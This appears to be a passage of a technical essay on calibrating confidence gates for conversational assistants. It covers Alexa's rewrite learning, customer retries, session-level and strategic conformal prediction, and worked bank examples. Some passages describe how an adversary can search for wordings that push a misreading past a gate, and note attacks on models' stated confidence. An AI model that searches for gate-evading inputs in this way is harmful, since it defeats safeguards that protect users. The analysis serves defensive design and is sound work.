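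The definition would be more dangerous at a bank. Suppose several customers switch from "stop my card" to "block card" after a refusal, as in the earlier example, and the assistant cancels cards they wanted to freeze. They leave the chat and only find out when a shop declines their payment. The log would contain a failed wording followed by a successful one, so Amazon's method would learn to replace "stop my card" with "block card". The assistant would then cancel the card of anyone who said "stop my card", including people who had never tried to get past a refusal.

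Amazon had a safeguard against bad rewrites, but it used similar evidence. A separate model estimated from the customer's words and Alexa's response whether each exchange had caused friction. The safeguard withdrew a rewrite if its friction rate was significantly higher than that of the original wording. By 2021, this check ran every four hours, while the rewrites were updated daily. Soon after the album became available, the check could withdraw the rewrite of "play carter five", because the original wording would then begin to succeed.

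However, comparing friction rates favours silent errors over refusals. Suppose Alexa refuses 100 requests and all 100 count as friction. After rewriting, it acts on all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, but customers object to only 15 of the 40 errors. If the model counts only those 15 as friction, measured friction falls from 100% to 15% while the joint error rate rises from 0 to 40%, and the safeguard would keep the rewrite. Amazon's model could presumably recognise some wrong responses without an objection, so the real bias was probably smaller than in this example.

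The safeguard also missed most of the bad rewrites that annotators could identify. In the 2021 article, Ponnusamy and colleagues estimate from a sample of 921 that 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad, and that the safeguard removed about 12.9% of those. In a separate sample of 152 removals, 113 were justified. Weighting by traffic would improve these figures, since common rewrites build up evidence faster. For rare rewrites, Amazon predicted friction from features such as the intent and the song name, but these predictions were just moderately better than chance.

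The human annotations are the best evidence that the system mostly learned better wordings, because they did not depend on customers' complaints. But although an annotator can see that *Carter IV* is not *Carter V*, they often cannot tell which of several songs called "Fearless" a customer wanted.

### Rewriting changed the data it learned from

Once Amazon deployed the rewrites, new logs no longer showed how the original wordings would have fared without help. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, explain the problem with customers who want the song "Team" by Lorde but whom Alexa hears as asking for "theme":

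1. "Play theme" fails, customers rephrase, and the system learns to rewrite it as "play team by lorde".
2. The rewrite works. The next round of training leaves it out of the session and credits the success to "play theme".
3. "Play theme" now appears to succeed without help, so the system drops the rewrite.
4. Customers hear the wrong song again and rephrase, and the system eventually relearns what it has dropped.

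Always including the rewrite in the session causes the opposite error. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the session looks as if the customer tried the first phrase, failed and then tried the second. The original wording then appears defective although it would have worked, and the system may recover slowly or not at all.

The 2022 system instead weighted each rewrite by the probability that customers did better with it than without it. If the next request sounded much like the rewrite, the system reduced the influence of that sequence of requests, because the customer was probably still trying to correct something. When Amazon repeatedly retrained both versions on new feedback, the old one got worse at choosing rewrites and the new one improved. In nearly six weeks of live tests, the new version reduced defects by 22.7% to 31.2% in six languages. Ponnusamy and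 colleagues warn that if a popular rewrite suddenly became wrong, it could take a similar volume of negative feedback to outweigh its long record of success. Errors that nobody reports would not add to that feedback.

The same feedback would mislead anyone calibrating a confidence gate from these logs. Suppose Alexa interprets "play theme" correctly for 20% of customers without rewriting the request and 90% with it. An engineer who matches the original wording and its score with the final outcome would record 90% success. Requests with similar scores would look safe, so the engineer might lower the threshold enough to accept them. If the system then dropped the rewrite, as in step 3, the gate would still accept "play theme", and Alexa would get it wrong for 80% of customers.

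Exchangeability fails here because the calibration requests passed through the rewriter and the new request does not. Scoring the rewritten text would avoid this mismatch only while the list of rewrites stays the same, and Amazon changed the list daily. The mismatch is an example of performative shift, a change in the distribution of requests caused by deploying the system.

### The later system and Alexa+

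By 2024, the Markov chain was one of three sources of rewrites. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the other two in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*. One searched for similar requests that had satisfied the same customer or others, so "play imagine" could lead to John Lennon for one person and Ariana Grande for another. The other used a language model to generate wordings that nobody had tried. An algorithm then chose between the original request, the proposed rewrites and, when a rewrite was doubtful, a question such as "Did you mean...?", which the first system could not ask. The algorithm usually favoured options with a good record but sometimes tried uncertain ones.

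Amazon still used a model to judge whether customers were satisfied, now with up to two turns before and after each exchange as context, and checked it against human annotations of 20,000 turns. Rewriting reduced defects by 19.8% according to the model and 17.1% according to the annotators. These averages are fairly close, but they don't show how often the model missed individual misunderstandings. Among defective turns, about 93% of the feedback was implicit, such as an interruption or a rephrasing.

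Liu and colleagues also left unchanged a random 2% of the requests selected for rewriting, to measure the effect of the rewrites. Such a sample would help with calibration, because it shows how the original wordings currently perform. It would not show how customers would speak if Alexa had never rewritten anything, since they may have stopped phrasing requests carefully.

Amazon has since moved customers towards Alexa+. *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here's What's Changed* (Quintet, 2026) describes it as built on a new large language model. It reached Japan in early access in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether Alexa+ still rewrites requests or learns from rephrasings in this way. Liu and colleagues mention large language models only as a possible future improvement.

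Research on other language models suggests that follow-up messages remain an unreliable guide. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined these messages in two large collections of real conversations and tried to use them to improve the models' answers, with mixed results. Some users responded favourably when a model produced content that its safety training should have prevented. A system that treated those responses as a sign of success would learn to produce more of that content.

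## Retrying a calibrated gate: a worked example

A gate's error rate can rise just because people whose requests fail reword them and try again, even if nobody learns anything about the gate. How much it rises depends on how often reworded requests pass and are still wrong. The example below uses invented numbers.

### The same gate with more attempts

Suppose 80% of the requests to a bank's assistant are clear. On each attempt, a clear request has a 90% chance of passing with the right reading, a 1% chance of passing with a wrong one, and a 9% chance of rejection. The other 20% are obscure, and their chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The threshold stays the same, and the result of each rewording is independent of earlier results. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests over two attempts.

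| Attempt | Type | Requests | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clear | 80,000 | 72,000 | 800 | 7,200 |
| First | Obscure | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Second | Clear | 7,200 | 6,480 | 72 | 648 |
| Second | Obscure | 16,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 12,800 |

On first attempts, the gate accepts 76,800 requests and the assistant gets 2,800 of those wrong, a selective error rate of 3.6%. All 23,200 people whose requests were rejected then try again. The gate accepts another 9,752 requests, and the assistant gets 1,672 of those wrong. This brings the total to 4,472 errors among 86,552 accepted requests, or 5.2%. The error rate keeps rising with further attempts.

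| Attempts allowed | Acceptance rate | Joint error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Two | 86.6% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Five | 93.4% | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The gate treats each type of request the same way on every attempt. Accepted clear requests are wrong 1.1% of the time, and accepted obscure ones half the time. Most clear requests pass and are not retried, so the share of obscure requests rises from 20% of first attempts to 69% of second and 95% of third attempts. This raises the selective error rate to 17% among second attempts and 41% among third attempts. The gate rejects four fifths of the obscure requests on the first attempt, and retrying lets them in.

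For a request of one type, let *s* be the chance that an attempt passes and *w* the chance that it passes with a wrong reading. The chance that the request ends as an accepted misunderstanding within *N* attempts is

$$\frac{w}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and *w*/*s* is the share of acceptances that are wrong. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the matching formula for right answers in systems that generate several candidate answers and submit one that an imperfect checker accepts. Without a limit on attempts, the factor in brackets approaches 1, and the joint rate in the example becomes 0.8 × 0.01/0.91 + 0.2 × 0.10/0.20 = 10.9%.

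Something similar happens when a language model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the model solved the easy tasks early. They describe this by dividing tasks into easy and hard, much like the example here. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, hard tasks make up 42% of first attempts and, by their formula, 83% of second attempts. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and they could not explain the difference.

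Stroebl and colleagues also ask how many attempts to allow if a wrong program does more harm than a right one does good. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. The same reasoning applies to the bank, where second attempts bring 4.8 right actions for each wrong one but third attempts bring only 1.4. If undoing a wrong action costs four times what a right one is worth, the bank should allow a second attempt but not a third.

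The example probably overstates the effect. It assumes that everybody retries, whereas most of the Taiwanese bank's customers quit. If only a third of people tried once more, the selective rate would be 4.2% instead of 5.2%. It also assumes that each rewording has an independent chance of passing. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so asking again often repeats a mistake. Rejections may persist in the same way. Suppose half of the obscure requests never pass in any wording and the other half pass twice as often as before. The bank could not detect this from first attempts, because their results would be the same, but the selective rate with unlimited retries would be 6.5% instead of 10.9%.

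### When the second attempt adds information

Now suppose the assistant asks a useful question after a rejection, so the second attempt is a repair and not just a reformulation. On that attempt, an obscure request has a 60% chance of passing with the right reading, a 5% chance of passing with a wrong one, and a 35% chance of another rejection. The probabilities for clear requests are unchanged.

Of the 16,000 obscure requests that failed at first, 9,600 now pass with the right reading and 800 with a wrong one. In total, the gate accepts 93,752 of the 100,000 requests, and the assistant gets 3,672 of those accepted requests wrong. The selective error rate is 3.9%, slightly above the 3.6% for first attempts alone, and the acceptance rate rises from 77% to 94%. Rewording without new information gave a higher error rate (5.2%) and a lower acceptance rate (87%).

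The joint rate still rises, from 2.8% to 3.7%, because a second attempt can add an accepted misunderstanding but cannot remove one from the first. If the bank had promised a joint rate of at most 3%, it would break that promise even with this helpful kind of retry. The selective rate is a better measure of the improvement here, because customers get far more right answers at nearly the same risk per answer.

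### Three ways to break the guarantee

The proof behind the joint-rate guarantee used a hypothetical threshold at which an accepted misunderstanding is at least as likely as at the real one. At most 50 of the 1,000 cases are accepted misunderstandings at that threshold, so the probability is at most 5% if the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

When the bank treats each attempt as a separate request, the comparison holds for any wording it receives. The count fails if the people who retry are a self-selected group, or if people learn which wordings pass or deliberately search for them.

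Retrying causes selection even if the user knows nothing about the gate. If the calibration set consists of first attempts, 20% of its cases are obscure, but a second attempt has a 69% chance of being obscure. The second attempt is therefore more likely than a typical calibration case to be among the 50 bad ones, so the count no longer gives 5%.

Learning affects first attempts too. A customer who learns that "block card" passes may use it from then on, so her wording depends on the gate's earlier replies. Swapping her new request with an old one would put the learned phrase before the refusal that led her to it. That order is less likely than the real one, so the new request is not equally likely to be in every position, and the counting argument no longer holds.

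*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formalises a related problem, where a model's test inputs depend on its training data but the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed. When only the mix of inputs changes, an operator can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends this reweighting for mild shifts.

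Reweighting old examples may not correct for learned wordings, because customers may start using the same words to mean something else. Suppose 100 customers a week type "block card" and 95 of them want to cancel. Then another 60 a week, who want a temporary freeze, learn that the phrase passes and start typing it too. The classifier still gives the phrase the same score for cancellation, but only 95 of the 160 customers, or 59%, now want to cancel. Reweighting the old examples of "block card" would still give an estimate of 95%.

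In a deliberate search, someone tries wordings to raise the score without making the meaning clearer, and submits one that passes with a wrong reading. At most 50 of the 1,000 cases are still bad at the imaginary threshold, but this request is always one of them. The true probability of an accepted misunderstanding can therefore approach 100% while the count gives 5%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* lists cases where exchangeability fails, including queries that an adversary chooses after seeing the calibration set. The adversary may not need to see that set, since the gate's replies show which wordings pass. In the example, someone who could test 22 independent wordings of an obscure request on a copy of the gate would have about a 90% chance of finding one that passes with a wrong reading.

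### Does rewording separate confidence from correctness?

Selection raises the error rate even if the scores are equally informative for every wording. Searching for wordings is worthwhile only if some of them raise the score more than they improve the reading. Research on language models is mixed on how common such wordings are.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that they exist. It scores each option in multiple-choice tests by its best-scoring paraphrase, which raised the scores of wrong options about as much as right ones. With a small model on easy science questions in English, the average log-likelihood rose by 1.79 for wrong options and 1.50 for right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On harder questions in Spanish, right options gained slightly more (1.83 against 1.71), and accuracy rose by 4 points.

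A rise of 1.5 in log-likelihood multiplies a probability by about 4.5, which could easily push a wrong option over a fixed threshold. The risk is smaller for a gate that compares the options with each other, since equal gains would cancel out. But someone trying to get a particular misreading would keep only the wordings that favour it, so the gains would not be equal.

Rewording a question can also change whether the answer is right. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on paraphrased science questions. Some of their wrong answers became right, so trying again can sometimes help.

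By contrast, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that confidence scores changed little when they reworded the instructions. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models, using instructions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On two of their datasets, the average standard deviation across wordings was between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they did not reword the question itself, which is the part a customer changes when rewording a request.

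In the same experiment, most scores also changed little when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. Xia and colleagues show in a simulation that a score can be almost perfectly calibrated even if it depends only on how hard the question is. A stable score therefore isn't necessarily safe, because a gate using such a score would pass a right and a wrong reading of the same request equally easily.

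A model's internal states may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares the internal states of Qwen2-7B for right and wrong answers, each phrased five ways. In the part of those states that separates right from wrong, the variance between right and wrong answers was 17 times the variance between phrasings. But the phrasings only added openings such as "Simply put" to the answer, which is a much milder test than rewording a request.

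Adversarial changes have larger effects. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports attacks that reduced the confidence models state in words by up to 30% on average and often changed their answers. This shows that stated confidence is easy to manipulate, but lowering it would mostly cause unnecessary refusals. Someone who wants a misunderstanding to pass the gate needs to raise the score, and the result doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

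### Gates that reword requests themselves

A gate can generate several wordings of a question and compare the answers, instead of leaving customers to find other wordings themselves. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) did this in *Just rephrase it!* for models whose internal probabilities are hidden. They reworded each multiple-choice question ten times, took the most common answer, and used the share of wordings that produced it as the confidence score. If seven of the ten wordings give the same answer, the score is 0.7.

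They compared four kinds of rewording, from replacing words with synonyms to expanding the question with extra detail. On a set of hard science questions, Mistral-7B's calibration error was 25.8% when every answer was treated as certain, and the synonym version reduced it to 12%. The score also ranked right answers above wrong ones 85% of the time. But accuracy fell from 74% to 62%, perhaps because some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question.

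Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why agreement works. If rewording adds random noise with a logistic distribution to the model's internal representation, the share of wordings that give the leading answer equals the probability the model assigns to it. The method therefore recovers the model's confidence without access to its internals, even when that confidence is misplaced. It cannot restore information that the customer left out, since every faithful paraphrase of "stop my card" leaves it equally unclear what should happen to the card.

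The way a gate combines the wordings also matters. Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, took questions that a small model had declined and tried ten paraphrases of each. The system chose the answer with the highest average confidence, then compared either that average or the answer's highest score with the threshold. With the highest score, the system accepted more questions, but its error rate rose considerably. That rule is similar to letting a customer reword a request until one version passes. Averaging was safer but helped little on some datasets. On one standard reading test, the model had declined 3,411 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and averaging let it answer only 277 of them.

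A newer version combines paraphrases with conformal prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate each answer's probability from the model's internal state, then averaged its estimates over several paraphrases. They calibrated some gates on original questions and tested them on versions reworded by a language model, to imitate users who rephrase after calibration.

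With a target coverage of 90%, an ordinary single-wording score lost at most about 2.5 percentage points of coverage in this test, which used three models and five general benchmarks. Averaging the models' raw probabilities lost up to about 6 points. The trained network kept average coverage at 89.8% with averaging and 90.0% without it. The prediction sets were smaller mostly because of the network, and averaging mainly made them more consistent between wordings.

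Xin and colleagues prove that exchangeability holds for their scores if rewording a question twice gives the same distribution of wordings as rewording it once. That may be roughly true of a paraphrasing program that ignores the gate. The proof would not cover a customer who stops at the first wording that passes, because the gate's scores then determine the final wording. So the modest losses in their experiment are a poor guide to what would happen after many rejections.

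### Calibrating on whole sessions

The bank can deal with selection by calibrating on sessions instead of single attempts. A session contains every attempt at one request, and it counts as an error if it ends with the gate accepting a misunderstood request. Sessions from different customers can be exchangeable even though the attempts within each session are not.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses the same idea to translate instructions into formal logic through a series of prompts. Because each prompt depends on the one before, the method calibrates on whole sequences. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that calibrating each step of an AI agent's run well doesn't guarantee that the whole run is well calibrated, because the agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later.

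Calibrating on sessions restores the count but can break the comparison, which assumes that raising the threshold never turns a success into an error. Suppose a customer who wants a temporary freeze first types "pause my card", which scores 0.80 for freezing. If that failed, she would type "block card", which scores 0.85 for cancelling. At a threshold of 0.75, the assistant freezes her card. At 0.82, it rejects her first message, accepts the second and cancels the card. Logs recorded at 0.75 wouldn't reveal this error, because her first message was accepted and she never typed the second.

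The bank can avoid both problems by choosing a threshold in advance and recording new sessions at that threshold. It then uses the calibration rule only to decide whether to keep the threshold or reject everything. Rejecting everything causes no errors, so with these two options the comparison holds again. With 999 sessions and a 5% target, the rule allows up to 49 errors. In the example, the bank would expect about 45 errors if customers make up to two attempts and about 76 if they make up to five. The gate would probably pass in the first case and almost certainly fail in the second.

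The guarantee holds only while customers keep the same retry habits. If they make up to two attempts during calibration and up to five afterwards, the joint rate rises from 4.5% to 7.6%, although neither the gate nor the requests have changed. A friendlier rejection message might be enough to cause this. The bank could prevent it by enforcing the limit of two attempts, but customers could still learn or search for wordings that pass.

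### Splitting the error budget across attempts

The bank could instead set a separate threshold for each attempt. A session can end in at most one accepted misunderstanding, so the total error rate is the sum of the shares of sessions that end in an error on each attempt. With a total target of 5%, the bank might allow 3% of sessions to end in an error on the first attempt and 2% on the second, and pass the customer to a human if the gate rejects both attempts.

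The procedure first sets the threshold for first attempts. It then records new sessions at that threshold and uses their second attempts to set the second threshold. The order matters because the first threshold determines who makes a second attempt. The comparison holds at each stage because raising the second threshold can only turn accepted second attempts into rejections. With 999 sessions for each stage, the rule allows 29 errors on first attempts and 19 on second attempts. The gate in the example would produce about 28 and 17, close to both limits.

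*Consilience* (2026), a method for controlling communication between several AI models, also calibrates each round separately, using only runs that reached that round under a fixed procedure. But separate guarantees don't automatically cover someone who stops as soon as an attempt succeeds. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) acknowledges this about its own method for debates between models. Its guarantee holds for each round the operator specifies in advance. If the results determine when to stop, the guarantee needs a correction across rounds, and a simple one is to add up the rounds' error budgets.

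For the selective rate, the bank can apply the full 5% target to each attempt. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each attempt, so it stays below 5% if each of them does. In the example, 17% of accepted second attempts are wrong, so the second threshold would have to be much stricter than the first. If the bank wants statistical confidence in both limits, it must still divide the allowed chance of failure between them.

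Separate calibration also helps if the same score corresponds to a different accuracy later in a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6.4% on the first answer to 26.4% on the second. Averaged over three datasets, 23.7% of the conversations in which the model's confidence increased went from a right answer to a wrong one. A small network trained to match the accuracy observed at each turn reduced the second gap to 2.3%. Persuasion is harsher than ordinary rewording, but a threshold based on first answers would have been unsafe for second answers in this experiment.

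The main difficulty is collecting enough data. Even with no errors, the bank would need 59 accepted second attempts to show with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 5%. In the example, that takes about 600 sessions at the current threshold, and more at a stricter one. Later attempts are rarer, since only 13% of sessions reach a third. The bank must also know which attempt each request is. If a customer closes the chat and starts again, her third attempt looks like a first, and the assistant applies the most lenient threshold to it.

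## Calibrating against the wordings users might try

Calibrating on whole sessions protects a bank only while its customers keep the same retry habits. Alternatively, the bank can list in advance the wordings a customer might try, and calibrate as if every customer would find the worst one. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) developed this method in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* to handle people who change a model's input to get the prediction they want.

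### Scoring each request at its worst wording

The method builds on prediction sets. Let $s(x,y)$ be a misfit score that is higher the worse reading *y* fits wording *x*. In the example below, it is 1 minus the classifier's probability for that reading. Let $\mathcal D$ be a set of alterations, each of which turns a request into another wording, and include the option of changing nothing. An ordinary conformal method scores calibration request *i* by how badly its true meaning $Y_i$ fits its wording $X_i$. Strategic conformal prediction uses the worst score that the true meaning gets under any alteration in $\mathcal D$, and takes the lowest cut-off *t* for which

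$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\#\Big\{i:\ \sup_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}s(\Delta(X_i),Y_i)>t\Big\}+1\right)\le\alpha .$$

This is the usual conformal cut-off applied to the worst scores. It equals the *p*th smallest of them, where *p* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, a rule that Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove for ordinary scores in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. When a new request arrives, the system scores only the wording it receives and keeps every reading within the cut-off. Csillag and colleagues' main theorem states that the resulting set *C* contains the true meaning under all the alterations at once, with probability at least 1 − α:

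$$P\big(Y\in C(\Delta(X))\ \text{for every}\ \Delta\in\mathcal D\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The table gives invented misfit scores for the true meanings of ten past requests, each worded three ways. We set α to 20% because the sample is so small.

| Request | Original | Shortened | With a synonym | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
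| 4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Since 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, the cut-off is the ninth smallest score. That is 0.35 for the original wordings and 0.70 for the worst ones. With the ordinary cut-off of 0.35, five of the ten requests have at least one wording whose prediction set omits the true meaning.

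Suppose a new customer wants to freeze her card and types "stop my card". The classifier gives cancelling the card a probability of 0.55, freezing it 0.35 and ending a subscription 0.10. The ordinary cut-off keeps only readings with a probability of at least 0.65, so the set is empty and the assistant rejects the request. She then tries "shut off my card", which gets 0.68 for cancelling and 0.31 for freezing. The set now holds only cancelling, so the assistant cancels her card. The worst-case cut-off keeps every reading with a probability of at least 0.30, so with either wording the set would hold both cancelling and freezing, and the assistant would ask which she means.

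The proof has one more step than the ordinary one. The operator calculates every worst score by the same rule, so if the eleven requests are exchangeable, their worst scores are too. The new request's worst score is then equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, so it has at least a 9/11, or 82%, chance of being one of the nine lowest. If that score is within the cut-off, so are the scores of the request's other wordings.

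As before, α is an average over the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. For independent draws, Csillag and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the coverage of a particular cut-off falls short of 1 − α by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. That is 3.9 percentage points for 999 requests and δ = 5%. They extend the method to separate cut-offs for each true label or each group of inputs. With a cut-off for each intent, the bank's limit would hold for customers who want a freeze as well as on average across all customers. Groups should depend on something rewording cannot change, such as account type. Otherwise, a new wording could move a request into a group with a lower cut-off.

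### Retries within the list

Csillag and colleagues do not discuss confidence gates, but their theorem has a direct consequence for a gate that accepts a request only when its prediction set holds a single reading. If such a gate accepts a wording that the assistant misreads, the one reading in the set is wrong, so the set omits the true meaning. Hence

$$P(\text{some wording in }\mathcal D\text{ is accepted and wrong})\ \le\ P(\text{some wording's set omits }Y)\ \le\ \alpha .$$

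The share of requests that end as accepted misunderstandings stays within α even if the customer tries the listed wordings in any order she likes, chooses each one based on the gate's earlier replies, and stops whenever she wants. It also stays within α if an adversary tests the whole list on a copy of the gate and submits the most misleading wording. The bound holds even though persistent customers are a selected group, because each request counts once, however many attempts it takes.

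A gate with a plain confidence threshold can use the same idea. For each candidate threshold, the bank counts the calibration requests for which the gate would accept a wrong reading of at least one listed wording. Unlike the number of errors in recorded sessions, this count can never rise as the threshold rises, because it already covers every listed wording a customer might try next. The rule for the joint rate therefore applies, with its usual limit of 49 cases.

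This protection requires a stricter gate than most customers need. With the probabilities in the retry example, if customers try up to five wordings and stop at the first that passes, the gate accepts a misunderstanding for 7.6% of requests. But for 12.1% of requests, at least one of the five wordings would pass with a wrong reading, and worst-case calibration counts all of those requests.

The bound also applies only to the joint rate. If a long list makes the gate accept only 20% of requests, a joint rate of 5% allows a quarter of the accepted ones to be wrong. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends fixing the cut-off first, then using a separate labelled sample to measure how often the gate acts and how often it is wrong when it does. This also assumes exchangeability, so the bank's sample would have to include the wordings customers use after they have learned how the gate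 behaves.

### When the customer wants something else

The theorem assumes that altering the input doesn't change the true outcome. Csillag and colleagues call this restrictive but typical of research on strategic behaviour, and leave cases where the outcome changes to future work. The assumption is debatable in their credit and education examples, since someone who pays off a debt to improve a credit score also becomes less likely to default. It suits rewording better, because a customer who wants a weekend freeze still wants one after replacing "stop" with "block".

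Worst-case calibration can therefore cope with customers who learn to type "block card" when they want a freeze, a change that reweighting would miss. It starts from what the customer wants, so if the wordings listed for past freeze requests include "block card", the calibration scores already reflect how badly the classifier would do on that wording.

The list can also include repairs. Csillag and colleagues define alterations that depend only on the input, but their proof also works if an alteration depends on the true meaning, which the bank's staff know for past requests. If two customers typed "stop my card", the staff can add "freeze it until Monday" for one and "close it for good" for the other.

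The assumption fails when the customer changes what she wants. She might learn that the bank doesn't offer temporary freezes and decide to cancel after all, much as some Alexa customers settled for a different song. If the list for freeze requests contains "cancel my card", calibration counts cancelling as an error even though she now wants it, and the gate becomes too cautious. The bank could treat the cancellation as a new request with its own true meaning. But the assistant's reply prompted that request, so it may not be exchangeable with the calibration requests.

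*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) similarly divides a classifier's inputs into causal features, which affect the outcome when changed, and spurious ones, which affect only the prediction. It recommends relying on causal features. An assistant cannot follow that advice, because a customer's wording expresses their intent rather than causing it.

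### Building the list of wordings

Csillag and colleagues describe several ways to construct the alterations. One comes from strategic classification, which, as *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) describes it, studies people who can modify their features at a cost to receive a favourable prediction. Each person moves from *X* to the input *X′* that maximises a utility minus a cost:

$$\Delta(X)=\arg\max_{X'}\,\big[u(X')-c(X,X')\big].$$

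In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) work through a simple case with a linear classifier and a cost proportional to the squared distance moved, in which halving the cost factor doubles how far people move. Csillag and colleagues recommend including a range of costs, from one so high that nobody changes anything to one at which people respond fully.

For an honest customer, the utility might be the gate's confidence in its best reading, and the cost might be the effort of typing. An adversary's utility would be the misfit score of the true meaning, which the adversary wants high enough to keep that meaning out of the set. But ordinary customers see only whether a wording passed, so they cannot maximise either score precisely. The evidence from the Taiwanese bank and the telephone systems suggests that they more often repeat or shorten a message,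 or leave. The formula probably describes a determined attacker better than a typical customer.

Another approach is to simulate users. The operator feeds a request to a simulator, then feeds each result back in for a fixed number of rounds, much as a customer rewords after each rejection. Csillag and colleagues suggest using a language model for this, prompted to imitate particular groups of people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators based on language models with 451 people on 165 tasks, and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform in style, and lacking in realistic frustration or ambiguity. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic simulators.

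*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises simulators whose users cannot decline the goal they are given. This fault is harmless for worst-case calibration, because a customer who quits adds no further accepted misunderstandings. The lack of ambiguous messages is more serious, since terse or irritable messages such as "card. stop" may be the ones the assistant misreads. A bank could fill this gap by adding rewordings from its logs.

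The simulator must also preserve the meaning. If it turns a freeze request into a cancellation request, the classifier will get a bad score for classifying the new wording correctly. One such mistake is enough to determine the worst score. Xin and colleagues measured how similar their generated paraphrases were to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.70 to 0.84 on one reading-comprehension dataset, but only 0.37 to 0.59 on a dataset of longer scenarios. Low similarity doesn't prove that the meaning changed, but staff would need to check a sample.

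The remaining construction from Csillag and colleagues is a repeated local search. At each step, the simulated person tries a few small changes and keeps the one with the highest utility. For text requests, this would mean swapping or dropping a word or two after each rejection. The search doesn't require a model of how people talk, but the operator has to decide which changes count as small.

### Results on nine datasets

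Csillag and colleagues used nine datasets on subjects such as student dropout, spam, credit default and income, but none of their experiments involved reworded requests. They simulated people who altered their records to keep an unwanted outcome out of the prediction set. A spammer, for instance, tries to exclude the label "spam". They generated the alterations with either the utility-minus-cost formula or a local search that tried two random changes per step.

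Csillag and colleagues trained two versions of XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. One was a plain version, and the other was retrained over ten rounds on data altered in response to the previous round's model. They compared strategic with ordinary conformal prediction on both versions, with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows four of the datasets under the utility-minus-cost alterations. Coverage here means that the prediction set contained the true label under all the alterations.

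| Dataset | Model | Ordinary coverage | Strategic coverage | Labels added to average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | Plain | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Student dropout | Retrained | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Plain | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Retrained | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Online shopping | Plain | 44% | 89% | 0.14 |
| Online shopping | Retrained | 64% | 89% | 0.08 |
| Census income | Plain | 37% | 89% | 1.65 |
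| Census income | Retrained | 60% | 90% | 0.99 |

Across all 36 combinations of dataset, model and type of alteration, strategic coverage ranged from 87% to 92%, and ordinary coverage from 6% to 78%. Retraining the model raised ordinary coverage, but never to the target.

The larger sets would make a gate less useful. The census data have only two labels, above and below $50,000 a year, so adding 1.65 labels to the average set means at least 65% of the new sets held both. A gate that needs a single label would abstain on all of those. The increase was small for online shopping, so the effect on a gate depends heavily on how easily alterations can mislead its classifier.

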